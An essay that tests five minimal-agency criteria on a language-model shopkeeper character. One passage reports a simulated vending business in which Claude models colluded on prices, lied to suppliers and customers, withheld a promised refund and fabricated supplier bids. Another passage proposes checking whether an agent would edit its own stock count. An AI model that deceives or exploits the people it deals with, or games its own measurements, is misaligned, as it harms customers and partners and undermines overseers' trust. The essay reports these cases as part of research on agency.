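# Conflicting verdicts of minimal-agency criteria on the same language model character

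## The character being judged and the five criteria

A language model is a neural network that continues text. People who chat with one usually meet a character, a speaker with a name, a manner and apparent goals, recognisable from one reply to the next. Whether such a character acts, or only seems to, depends partly on the least a system must have to count as acting. This lower limit is called minimal agency, and it does not assume consciousness, reflection or moral responsibility. Theorists disagree about where the limit lies, and five of their criteria give different verdicts on the same character. The disagreement is hard to judge unless the character and the machinery behind it stay fixed while the criteria change.

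### How a model voices a character

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for each token that might come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The weights, which are numbers set by training, stay the same throughout.

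The network learns to voice people in pre-training, when developers train it to predict the next token across a vast body of books, articles, code and forum posts. Much of that text is by or about people, and predicting it well requires keeping track of what they want and believe. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story completed by a model that had only been pre-trained. Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job. David has been seeking the same job for months, and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story, the model needs some representation of both people's motives, including the one David hides.

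To make a language model act as an assistant, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and "the Assistant" and have the model complete the Assistant's turn. One early method, from 2021, placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question. Developers now also use post-training, which adjusts the model's weights to make helpful and accurate replies from the Assistant more likely and harmful ones less likely. A business that builds on the model can then give the character another name, a job and a goal through a system prompt, a block of instructions that users normally do not see.

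In 2023, Shanahan and his co-authors proposed describing the result as role-play. They meant this as an antidote to anthropomorphism, since it lets one use words like "believes" and "wants" for the part without applying them literally to the system that plays it. They illustrated why the system is more like an improvising performer than an actor with a script using the game of twenty questions. A model asked to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it need not settle on one, because each answer only has to fit the earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. They argued that characters work the same way. At any moment a range of characters fits the conversation so far, and that range shifts and narrows as the conversation goes on. They added that the system can easily be made to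 commit to an object in the game, for instance by writing it down in a hidden monologue.

Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator (the pre-trained model together with the sampling program and an interface) has no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense". In their view, a dialogue agent does act, but not for itself, while a character can role-play having full agency. They concede that the distinction between acting for oneself and role-playing it starts to look moot once the role-play has real effects, for example through email. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) adds that when an agent with tools buys something, the purchase is real, and in that narrow context role-play differs little from authentic agency. On his account, such an agent still has no needs or desires of its own for its goals to reflect, though he allows that a longer lifetime and a persistent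 memory might reduce that difference as well.

The 2023 paper focused mainly on the raw, pre-trained model. Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put more weight on the character that post-training produces. According to their theory, the persona selection model, the network learns to simulate many personas in pre-training, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this persona, and its traits largely explain how the AI assistant behaves.

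Some of the better evidence for this comes from how narrow training spreads. Models that researchers train to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests also express a desire to harm humans. This is easier to explain if the training shifted the network's picture of who the Assistant is than if it taught only a coding habit. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad change does not appear, although the code is much the same. So the character has coherent traits. Hamlet does too, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the theory, points out that one can discuss his psychology although he is not real.

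Marks and colleagues roughly define an agent as something that prefers some futures to others, reasons about what its actions would lead to, and acts to bring about the futures it prefers. They admit that no definition of agency or goal-directed behaviour is well established and that the abstraction itself may be unsuitable. They also leave open whether some goals might lie in the network outside any persona. Their definition is too demanding for minimal agency because it requires reasoning about consequences, which a bacterium does not do.

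### What a verdict could be about

Several things in a chat with a language model could be candidates for agency, so we have to specify which one we are judging. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) classify the candidates for the owner of any mental states such systems have. Their list also works for agency, because an action needs an owner as much as a belief does. We can call the thing a verdict is about the verdict's bearer.

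The first candidate is the model itself, the mathematical function that the architecture and weights define. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects it because it is abstract, does not change during a conversation, and produces very different behaviour in different contexts. The second is a physical instance, a particular piece of hardware running the model. But a data centre may send successive messages of a single conversation to servers in New York, Texas and California, and one processor may handle many conversations at once. Much of the literature therefore prefers the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. But some services switch models partway through, so a single conversation can involve several virtual instances. For this reason Chalmers favours the thread, a chain of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation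 from the one before. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the entities we talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that nothing in this list lasts long enough to be the character people believe they are talking to. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights carry over from one run of the network to the next, and that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over, because the network stores intermediate results for every token it processes and retrieves them at later steps. In Llama 3 70B, which they estimate is at least 20 times smaller than the leading models, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions (8 heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions). Birch could reply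 that a computer can rebuild all those stored results from the transcript and the weights, so they may enrich the processing without adding anything that the transcript and weights did not already determine. The five criteria differ on how much continuity an agent needs.

Beckmann and Butlin add the persona as a serious candidate, either as it appears in a single conversation or as something the model can voice repeatedly. They base this on work that found directions in a network's internal activity corresponding to character traits, which suggests that personas have a repeatable basis inside the model. Once a character has tools, another candidate matters too, namely the whole system, which includes the model, the prompt, the program that runs the model, the tools and any stored notes. The same choice comes up with a thermostat, where one can ask about the sensor on the wall or the entire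 heating circuit.

The candidate for minimal agency here is the character. A correct verdict on the model or the whole system can still leave open whether the character qualifies.

### The simulated business

Some characters already have jobs, and the test case is modeled on one of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the evaluation company Andon Labs in which the model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, starting with $500. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, manage inventory and set prices, and its score is its final bank balance. Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2* adds that the simulation includes adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017.59, beating the previous record for a model, $5,478.20 by Google's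 Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000.

Andon Labs also noticed that the model colluded on prices, deceived other players, took advantage of one who was desperate, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. In one message it told a player that it and Owen Johnson were aligning on $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and invited the player to charge similar prices. It had also promised a customer called Bonnie a $3.50 refund and not sent it. In the reasoning text about this refund, the plan changes every few sentences. It begins as telling her that the payment has gone through, which is rejected as dishonest, then becomes ignoring her, then paying her because answering more emails would take time worth more than $3.50, and finally leans towards skipping the refund after all. The apparent goal of making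 more money stays the same throughout.

The behaviour was partly due to the prompt, which told the model that it would be "judged solely on your bank account balance" and should "do what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic calls this wording unusually direct in inviting single-minded optimisation. It is not certain what part the wording played, but advises developers to be careful with such language. The behaviour has since recurred. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a later Claude model fabricating supplier bids in the same family of simulations.

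Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tried a real shop. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The prompt made it the owner of a vending machine, told it to make a profit, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Willison's blog post on the experiment, *Project Vend*, lists a notes tool, web search, a way to message customers and control over prices among Claudius's tools. A Claude model in this line of work also told people it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, so a character's reports about itself are poor evidence of what it is.

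### The shopkeeper

The shopkeeper is an invented character that borrows from both of these shops. Its system prompt makes it the owner of a small shop, gives it a name and a courteous, thrifty manner, and tells it to keep the shop profitable. It has a specific target of 40 items in stock and a positive bank balance. The same model plays the shopkeeper with the same prompt in three setups.

| Setup | What informs it about the shop | What its text can do | What carries over to a new conversation | What starts it |
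|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whatever a user types | Advise the user | Nothing | A user's message |
| B | Readings of stock and balance, which a program feeds in after each action | Order goods, set prices, email suppliers | Nothing | The operator, who starts the loop |
| C | The same readings as in B | The same as in B, and write notes | Its own notes | A timer |

Suppose stock has fallen to 28 and a delivery of 12 items, which would have restored it to 40, gets lost. In setup A the shopkeeper has no information about this until a user mentions it, and then it can suggest calling the supplier. If the user doesn't mention it, or makes up a different number, the conversation continues anyway. In setup B the next reading still shows 28, the text of the order is still in the conversation, and the shopkeeper can email the supplier or order again and then get a new reading. In setup C the conversation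 containing the order may be over. The timer starts a new one the next morning without any message from a person, and the program puts the shopkeeper's notes at the beginning, including a line saying that 12 items were due.

Some facts about the case are fixed. The operator, the person or firm that runs the shop's software, chose the target, wrote the prompt and installed the timer. The operator pays for the hardware whether the shop does well or badly, and can stop the program at any time. Nothing that happens in the shop changes the model's weights. "The shopkeeper orders stock" is shorthand for the model producing text in the shopkeeper's voice and a program turning that text into an order. The shorthand doesn't assume that anyone acts, since that is the question in dispute.

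### The five criteria

A bacterium and a thermostat make convenient reference points, since neither talks and people's intuitions about them tend to be firm.

On the feedback criterion, a system has a purpose if it uses the gap between a target and the observed result to correct its behaviour. The textbook case is a thermostat set to 20 degrees that switches the heating on when it registers 18. A bacterium swimming towards sugar also corrects its course, turning more often when the concentration drops.

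Individuality is the condition that a system produces or sustains itself and so marks itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium meets it by building its own membrane from nutrients it takes in, and would soon die if it stopped. The thermostat doesn't meet it, because a factory made its casing and someone else has to replace the casing if it cracks. The condition matters most to the enactive school, which grounds mind and agency in self-maintaining, embodied activity. That school's fuller definition of agency combines individuality with other conditions.

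Normativity requires that the system's activity can succeed or fail by some standard. A thermostat that leaves a room freezing fails, but by a standard the householder chose. Strict versions of the criterion require the standard to come from the system itself. This seems to be the case for a bacterium, for which swimming away from food is a mistake because it will starve.

Interactional asymmetry requires the system to cause changes in how it interacts with its surroundings more than the surroundings do. A bacterium causes its own movement when it swims with its flagella, but not when it drifts in a current. The thermostat is a difficult case because it switches the heating, but only when the room's temperature crosses the setting.

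Stance-based criteria count a system as an agent if an observer can predict its behaviour well enough by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, a strategy the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Versions differ on how well the strategy must predict and whether a simpler explanation would disqualify the system. Shanahan notes that one can say a thermostat "thinks" the room is too cold without expecting to discuss the weather with it. Similarly, saying that a bacterium "wants" sugar lets us predict which way it will swim, but little else.

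## Feedback and the correction of errors

The feedback criterion came out of wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this project led the two to write a short essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

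### The 1943 criterion

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) studied an object's inputs and outputs and ignored its internal construction. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and defined a narrower class, teleological behaviour, in which the object's actions are controlled by the error, the difference between its present state and the goal. This is negative feedback, because the returning signal restrains output that would otherwise go past the goal.

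A torpedo that homes in on its target qualifies as purposeful. A clock doesn't, although someone designed it with a purpose, because its hands don't move toward any final position. A gun doesn't either, since one can just as well fire it at random. A striking snake is a borderline case because it needs a signal from the frog to begin, but the strike is over too quickly for further signals to correct it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" therefore classes the strike as purposeful without feedback.

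"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is about purpose and does not define an agent. Using its criterion to test for minimal agency requires the further assumption that anything with purpose in the paper's sense is a minimal agent.

### The stock-control loop

For the shopkeeper, the loop is a subtraction:

error = target − reading

In setup B, the target is 40 and the reading is 28, so the error is 12 and the shopkeeper orders 12 items. If nothing sells in the meantime, the next reading should be 40 and the error 0. If the delivery gets lost, the error stays at 12, and the shopkeeper can order again without knowing what went wrong. Without a later check, the shelf would stay short.

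The loop can also go wrong. Suppose the delivery was only late. If the shopkeeper has ordered another 12, both deliveries arrive, stock reaches 52 and the error is −12. Rosenblueth and his co-authors described a machine that overshoots a moving light, gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and eventually misses altogether. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. In a shop, the usual remedy is to subtract what is already on its way:

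order = target − reading − items on the way

While the delivery is pending, this gives 40 − 28 − 12 = 0. Once the supplier confirms the loss, it gives 40 − 28 − 0 = 12.

Some feedback systems predict. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, while an amoeba just follows what it is reacting to. If the shop sells 3 items a day and deliveries take 4 days, stock will fall from 28 to 16 before an order arrives, so the shopkeeper should order 24 to bring it to 40. A language model can do this sum easily. On the 1943 classification, this makes its behaviour a more advanced kind of feedback behaviour, but even the simple kind has a purpose.

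In setup C, the shopkeeper keeps notes between conversations, including how many items are on order. If the operator of setup B starts a new conversation while a delivery is pending, the shopkeeper sees only a reading of 28 and orders another 12. In setup C, it can read in its notes that 12 items are due and wait. But if the delivery is lost and nobody deletes that note, the shopkeeper calculates every morning that it needs to order 0 items, and the feedback loop no longer corrects the shortage.

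Setup A is closer to the snake. A user types that stock is 28, the shopkeeper recommends ordering 12, and it may never learn what happened. If the user later reports that the delivery never arrived, the shopkeeper can change its advice, but the user is then acting as both the sensor and the ordering tool. There is also a smaller feedback loop within the chat, where a user who complains that an answer was too long usually gets a shorter one. This also corrects an error, but the goal is a satisfactory reply, so it is not evidence of whether the shopkeeper is trying to keep 40 items in stock.

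### Taylor, the thermostat and the marble

The 1943 essay defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected that this definition covers a static object with other things moving around it, such as a boulder in a stream. He was right, but the objection barely weakens the essay, which had already conceded that the word "behaviour" was too broad to be useful without qualifying adjectives. The boulder's behaviour would not count as purposeful.

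His other complaint is harder to answer. He argued that it is difficult to identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in people's purposes. We say that the shopkeeper's goal is 40 items on the shelf because the operator wrote that in the prompt. But the loop would also stop ordering if the stock counter read 40 and the shelf were empty, so the goal could instead be a reading of 40. The two goals produce the same orders as long as the counter works.

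In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the essay. *The Things We Do*, a later book on feedback control and behaviour, reproduces their central example, a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls steered it instead of a human driver. The example is effective against the idea that only living things can have purposes, but it does less to settle which goal a machine has, since we recognise the car's goal so readily partly because we know what human drivers can intend. Taylor tied purpose to belief and desire, in a sense so broad that a person whose chair collapses counts as having "believed" it would hold.

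I think an experiment is the better way to identify the goal. The operator could give the shopkeeper a tool that edits the recorded stock count. If it uses the tool to set the count to 40 and stops ordering, its goal was the count. If it leaves the count alone and keeps ordering, its goal was more likely the actual stock, although it might have refrained because the prompt or its training discourages tampering.

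Many people would object that the criterion is too easy to meet. A thermostat corrects errors, so it has a purpose, and if purpose is enough for agency, a thermostat is an agent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, takes the objection further with a marble in a bowl, which nobody thinks is trying to get anywhere. The marble rolls back to the bottom when pushed in any direction, so it reaches the same state by many routes (plasticity) and returns to it when disturbed (persistence). Philosophers had taken these two features to be the marks of goal-directed behaviour.

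The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by adding conditions, but Bedau found a counterexample to each version he considered. Requiring at least two independent variables excludes the marble and a simple pendulum, but not a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes that pendulum, but not one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Nagel later required that the system's own structure, not just the laws of nature, produce the balance between disturbance and correction. His example was the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine and stops doing so when disconnected. But a marble also stops returning to the bottom of a bowl if someone shatters the bowl. Bedau concluded that an account without values cannot distinguish these cases from goal-directed systems, so the question falls under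 the normativity criterion.

The 1943 essay excluded the marble by requiring active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy for its output. But in their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped this requirement by allowing passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a compass needle. Another way to exclude the marble is to require a target that can be changed without rebuilding anything. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 22 makes the same device settle at 22, while moving a marble's resting place requires tilting the bowl or making a new one. The shopkeeper is even easier to redirect, since the operator only has to type 60 instead of 40. This seems to me a real difference, but it excludes only the marble, so anyone who also wants to exclude thermostats needs a stricter criterion.

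### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would switch to another policy were its actions to have different effects. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the available information. The idea is that an agent chooses its actions for their effects, so a change in the effects should change the actions.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse can get the cheese by going the way it intended or by slipping, so the chance of success if it chooses right is

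pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, 0.30. Now the experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The two figures swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese should start choosing left. Changing p to 0.25, so that it usually slips, should have the same effect. If the mouse goes on choosing right whatever the experimenter does to p and q, its choices do not depend on where they lead.

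The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, for instance by learning over repeated trials. Kenton and his co-authors therefore distinguish interventions on a mechanism, which hold across all trials and give the system a chance to adapt, from interventions on a single trial, to which it cannot adapt. To represent this, they add a variable for each mechanism to an ordinary causal diagram, including one for the mouse's decision rule and others for the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese. An arrow from the cheese's location to the decision rule means that changing the location would change the rule. Their algorithm uses a full set of such experiments to identify, under certain assumptions, which variables are decisions and which are the objectives they serve.

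A thermostat fails this test. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat is set to 20 degrees and reads 18, so it switches the heater on. The room drops to 16 degrees, doubling the error from 2 degrees to 4, and the thermostat keeps the heater running. It responds to the error but doesn't adjust when its response makes the error worse. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as an agent. They treat most trained reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards, in the same way, because the policy is frozen once training ends and the training process is what would have adapted.

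The shopkeeper's weights are frozen too, but its orders can still change, because the model's output depends on the conversation so far. Suppose stock is at 28 and the supplier has switched from single items to cartons of six without announcing it. The shopkeeper orders 12, and 72 items arrive, bringing stock to 100. Each time sales bring stock back down to 28, a spreadsheet formula that orders 40 minus the reading will order 12 again. A shopkeeper that has worked out what happened will order 2 cartons. The causal test distinguishes the shopkeeper from the formula, but the 1943 criterion does not, because both use the error to decide what to order.

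It is less clear whether the shopkeeper's *policy* has changed. If its policy is the function from the whole conversation to the next reply, the weights fix that function and the cartons don't affect it. If its policy is the rule that links a stock reading to the size of an order, the rule has changed from 12 to 2. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) identified a similar problem in the original proposal, *Discovering Agents*, which two of them had worked on. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without the extra mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in one drawing and none in the other. They also regard the algorithm as theoretical rather than something one could apply in practice.

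I would treat the rule that links readings to orders as the shopkeeper's policy. If we instead described a person as a fixed function from everything that has ever happened to them to what they do next, nobody would adapt to anything. Kenton and his co-authors want people to count as agents, so they can't describe people's policies that way, and I see no good reason to do it only for language models.

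Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turned the causal definition into a set of conditions that they call functional agency. A system has it if it generates actions towards an objective using information from its environment, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. Each condition comes in degrees, and they graded several systems, including these:

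| System | How it generates actions | Its model of outcomes | How it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the current temperature | None | Not at all |
| Autonomous car | Uses an estimate of the state of the car and its surroundings | Models what steering and braking will do | Adjusts to conditions |
| Language model | Uses the context built up during a session | Correlations between prompts and responses | Adjusts to the context |

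The thermostat does not qualify because it cannot adapt. The language model ranks level with the car on adaptation but below it on its model of outcomes, because knowing what tends to occur together is weaker than knowing what an action will cause. This grading suits setup A better than setup B, because in setup B the shopkeeper's conversation contains a record of what it did and what happened next, which is the kind of evidence needed to learn the effects of its actions. We can't tell from the label "language model" whether the model uses the record this way. Miehling and colleagues also limit functional agency to autonomy over means, so it does not matter to them that the operator chose the target.

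### Measuring goal pursuit

A system can correct its errors and still do it half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to measure how far models use the abilities they have towards a goal they have been given, separately from how good those abilities are. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose that random stacking produces towers of 15 cm, that a model could manage 17.5 cm given how well it measures blocks, and that it actually builds towers of 17 cm. Its score is then 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does its best.

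The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, 30 times for each task and number of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had random noise of about 10 percent, so measuring a block several times gave a better estimate of its height. To estimate R*, the researchers tested how accurately each model measured a block when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy.

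Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Each took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. The equivalent for a shopkeeper would be counting stock once with an unreliable scanner and then placing a large order.

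The task most relevant to the feedback criterion required models to build two towers of similar height while the environment replaced 20 percent of their actions with random ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran Anthropic's office shop, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high, meaning they handled the disruptions about as well in the full task as when they only had to build a given pair of towers. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect at building a given pair but did no better than the others in the full task.

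The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, but even the encouraged model stayed well below what it could achieve. It is unclear how much of this still holds, because these models are several generations old and the study left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's responses. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a low score might also reflect a competing goal from training, such as keeping answers short.

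A more recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also looked inside the model. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes one step at a time, with the whole maze visible at every step. They used 300 random mazes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 with six wall densities, and ran each one ten times. The model chose the best move less often as mazes got bigger and denser. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model's moves depended on the task rather than on quirks of the layout.

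The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. About 97 percent of its moves were optimal, but 75 percent of the others went towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67.3 percent of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching mazes without a key (71.4 against 75.5 percent). So a model can reliably pursue its assigned goal and also move towards something that merely looks like a goal. Similarly, a good record of restocking would not show that the shopkeeper's orders are influenced only by the figure of 40 items.

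Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers used to extract information from a network's internal activity. They recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of the model's position and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is some evidence that a represented goal guides the correction, although the 1943 criterion does not require a represented goal.

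### The verdict for each setup

In setup A, the shopkeeper does not meet the feedback criterion for the shop. It can give good advice about stock, but it receives a stock count only if a user chooses to supply one. It would meet the criterion if a user followed the advice and reported the count each time, but the feedback loop would then run through the user, and the purpose would belong at least as much to the user and the character together as to the character alone.

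In setup B, the character meets the criterion, but the whole loop of model, program and tools meets it most clearly, just as the whole heating circuit, rather than the sensor, keeps a room warm. The character has a claim because the comparison between 28 and 40 and the choice of how to respond both happen in text in the shopkeeper's voice. If the program did the subtraction and the model only wrote polite emails to the supplier, the character would lose that claim. The operator can also check whether the readings matter by feeding in false ones. If the shopkeeper orders 12 items whether the reading is 28 or 40, it is not using feedback, even if it often talks about stock levels.

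Setup C gets the same verdict, and the correction can now continue after a conversation ends. The timer doesn't affect the verdict because the criterion concerns what steers the behaviour, not what starts it. The verdict would change if the shopkeeper trusted its notes over its readings, so that a note about 12 items being due kept it from ever reordering.

Under the stricter causal version, setups B and C pass only if the shopkeeper changes its orders once the supplier starts delivering in cartons of six. I expect a current model would, since its readings show the unexpected jump to 100 items. In setup A, it can adjust its advice when a user describes the change, but it cannot discover the change on its own. If the shopkeeper in setup B or C kept ordering 12 cartons whenever stock fell to 28, it would be in the same position as the thermostat with the rewired heater.

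## Individuality and whether the character sustains itself

A thermostat meets the feedback criterion even though a factory made it and someone else has to repair it. Enactivists consider that criterion too lenient. Their best-known definition of agency starts with what makes a system one thing, separate from its surroundings, before addressing what the system does.

### The 2009 definition and the bacterium

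Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), began with what they took most existing definitions to share: an agent does something by itself, in some environment, and has a goal or norm that guides it. They drew three conditions from this (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity) and then looked for a kind of organisation that would produce all three. Their full definition concerns a system S, its environment E and a coupling C, meaning one of the ways in which the two affect each other. S is an agent for C if and only if both of the following hold:

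1. S is an open autonomous system.
   - S is a network of processes. Each one depends on at least one other in the network and makes at least one other possible, and any of them would tend to die out on its own.
   - The outside processes that can affect S, and that S affects, make up E.
   - S needs certain conditions in order to continue. S determines what these conditions are, but whether they hold depends on E.
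2. S modulates C adaptively.
   - S changes the constraints that govern how it and E affect each other.
   - This change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

In a bacterium, chemical reactions build and maintain the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals from drifting apart, so the reactions can continue. This mutual dependence makes the bacterium an individual. An observer can find its boundary by checking which processes depend on which. The bacterium needs the sugar in the water around it, but the sugar lies outside the boundary because it would be there without the bacterium.

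The other two conditions build on this one. Because the network needs sugar to continue, more sugar is good for it and less is bad, by a standard that nobody else had to set. The bacterium also influences how much sugar it meets by changing how often its flagella reverse their rotation, which changes where it swims. The sugar it reaches feeds the reactions that maintain the flagella. Barandiaran and colleagues call individuality a precondition for the other two conditions because the standard has to belong to an individual and the movement has to come from one.

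Individuality is not enough for agency, though. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis makes and maintains itself, but it does nothing to drive the water in, so the intake is not an action. A kitten is an individual too, but it isn't acting when its mother pulls it close to warm it. Gas in a bottle isn't even an individual, because only the bottle holds it together.

### Why the system has to draw its own boundary

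A table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp form a "workplace" only because we use them together. The parts of a clock are physically connected, but which of them belong to it *as a clock* still depends on people who want to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every individual needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on without end.

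The regress shows only that some individuals must mark themselves off, not that every agent must. People are self-sustaining individuals, so the regress stops with them, and they can draw boundaries around clocks, companies and characters. A better reason for the condition is that an action should belong to whatever performs it. If observers could put the boundary wherever they liked, they could also decide whether the shopkeeper or its operator had ordered the 12 items.

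Under the definition, being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the processes in the network could also be patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. For example, someone who runs every morning gets tired early, goes to bed early, and so finds it easy to get up and run. Each habit makes the others easier, and practice strengthens them all, but they fade if she stops for long enough.

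*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes a person's identity as a mesh of such habits. Someone who thinks of himself as a philosopher struggles to get a paper right, and that struggle keeps him a philosopher. His metabolism keeps him alive but doesn't explain why he works on the paper. A language model's character has its best chance of meeting the condition in the habit version, because it has a manner and routines but no body to maintain.

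### What would the individual in ChatGPT be?

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT does not meet the individuality condition. People build and maintain it, it works in an environment that others have set up, and its activity does not produce or directly affect it. They compare a model whose only memory is its text to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide what he does.

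They also find it difficult to say what the system is. It could be the input, which the program converts into a matrix of numbers, the transformer, which is the kind of network behind ChatGPT and consists of a set of operations on such matrices, or the hardware. None of these is a network of processes that need each other to keep going. The weights do not decay on the disk when nobody runs them, and the processors work the same way whatever they are computing.

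Relying on outside help can't be disqualifying, because the bacterium relies on sugar and the kitten relies on its mother, and both are individuals under the 2009 definition. The stronger reason is that ChatGPT's activity does nothing to keep it in existence. A candle flame comes closer to meeting the individuality condition, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour produces the heat. Nobody thinks a flame is an agent, as Tomczyk (2024) points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?*. But the comparison shows that the condition has little to do with intelligence, so better performance would not help ChatGPT meet it.

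A defender of ChatGPT could answer that its replies do keep it going. Good replies attract subscribers, subscribers pay for servers, and the servers produce more replies. But this loop of mutual dependence runs through engineers, accountants and customers, so if it makes anything an individual, it makes the business one, with ChatGPT as a part.

A user would say she is talking to the character, not to the input, the transformer or the hardware, so the verdict on ChatGPT does not settle the question for the character.

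### Whether a character lasts through a conversation

Birch argues that no character lasts beyond a single reply, and if so, no character can sustain itself. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) sets out his argument to rebut it. The argument rests partly on the scattering of a conversation across data centres. It also rests on the design of many leading models, which are "mixtures of experts" with many subnetworks and a gating mechanism that selects which of them to use. Birch thinks the transcript isn't enough to make a character last, just as a doctor's clinical notes aren't enough to make her successor the same person.

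Keeling and Street rely on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of causal connections, such as a memory, a lasting belief or an intention that someone later carries out. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, memories included, she would presumably continue the first doctor's mental life. Two running copies of one model are duplicates in this sense. Keeling and Street admit that this reply doesn't cover services that send harder questions to a larger model, or different routes through a mixture-of-experts model.

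They conceded more about routes than they needed to. The gating mechanism normally selects afresh for every token, so even a short sentence uses many routes. If a change of route ended a character, no character would last a whole sentence, even on a single machine.

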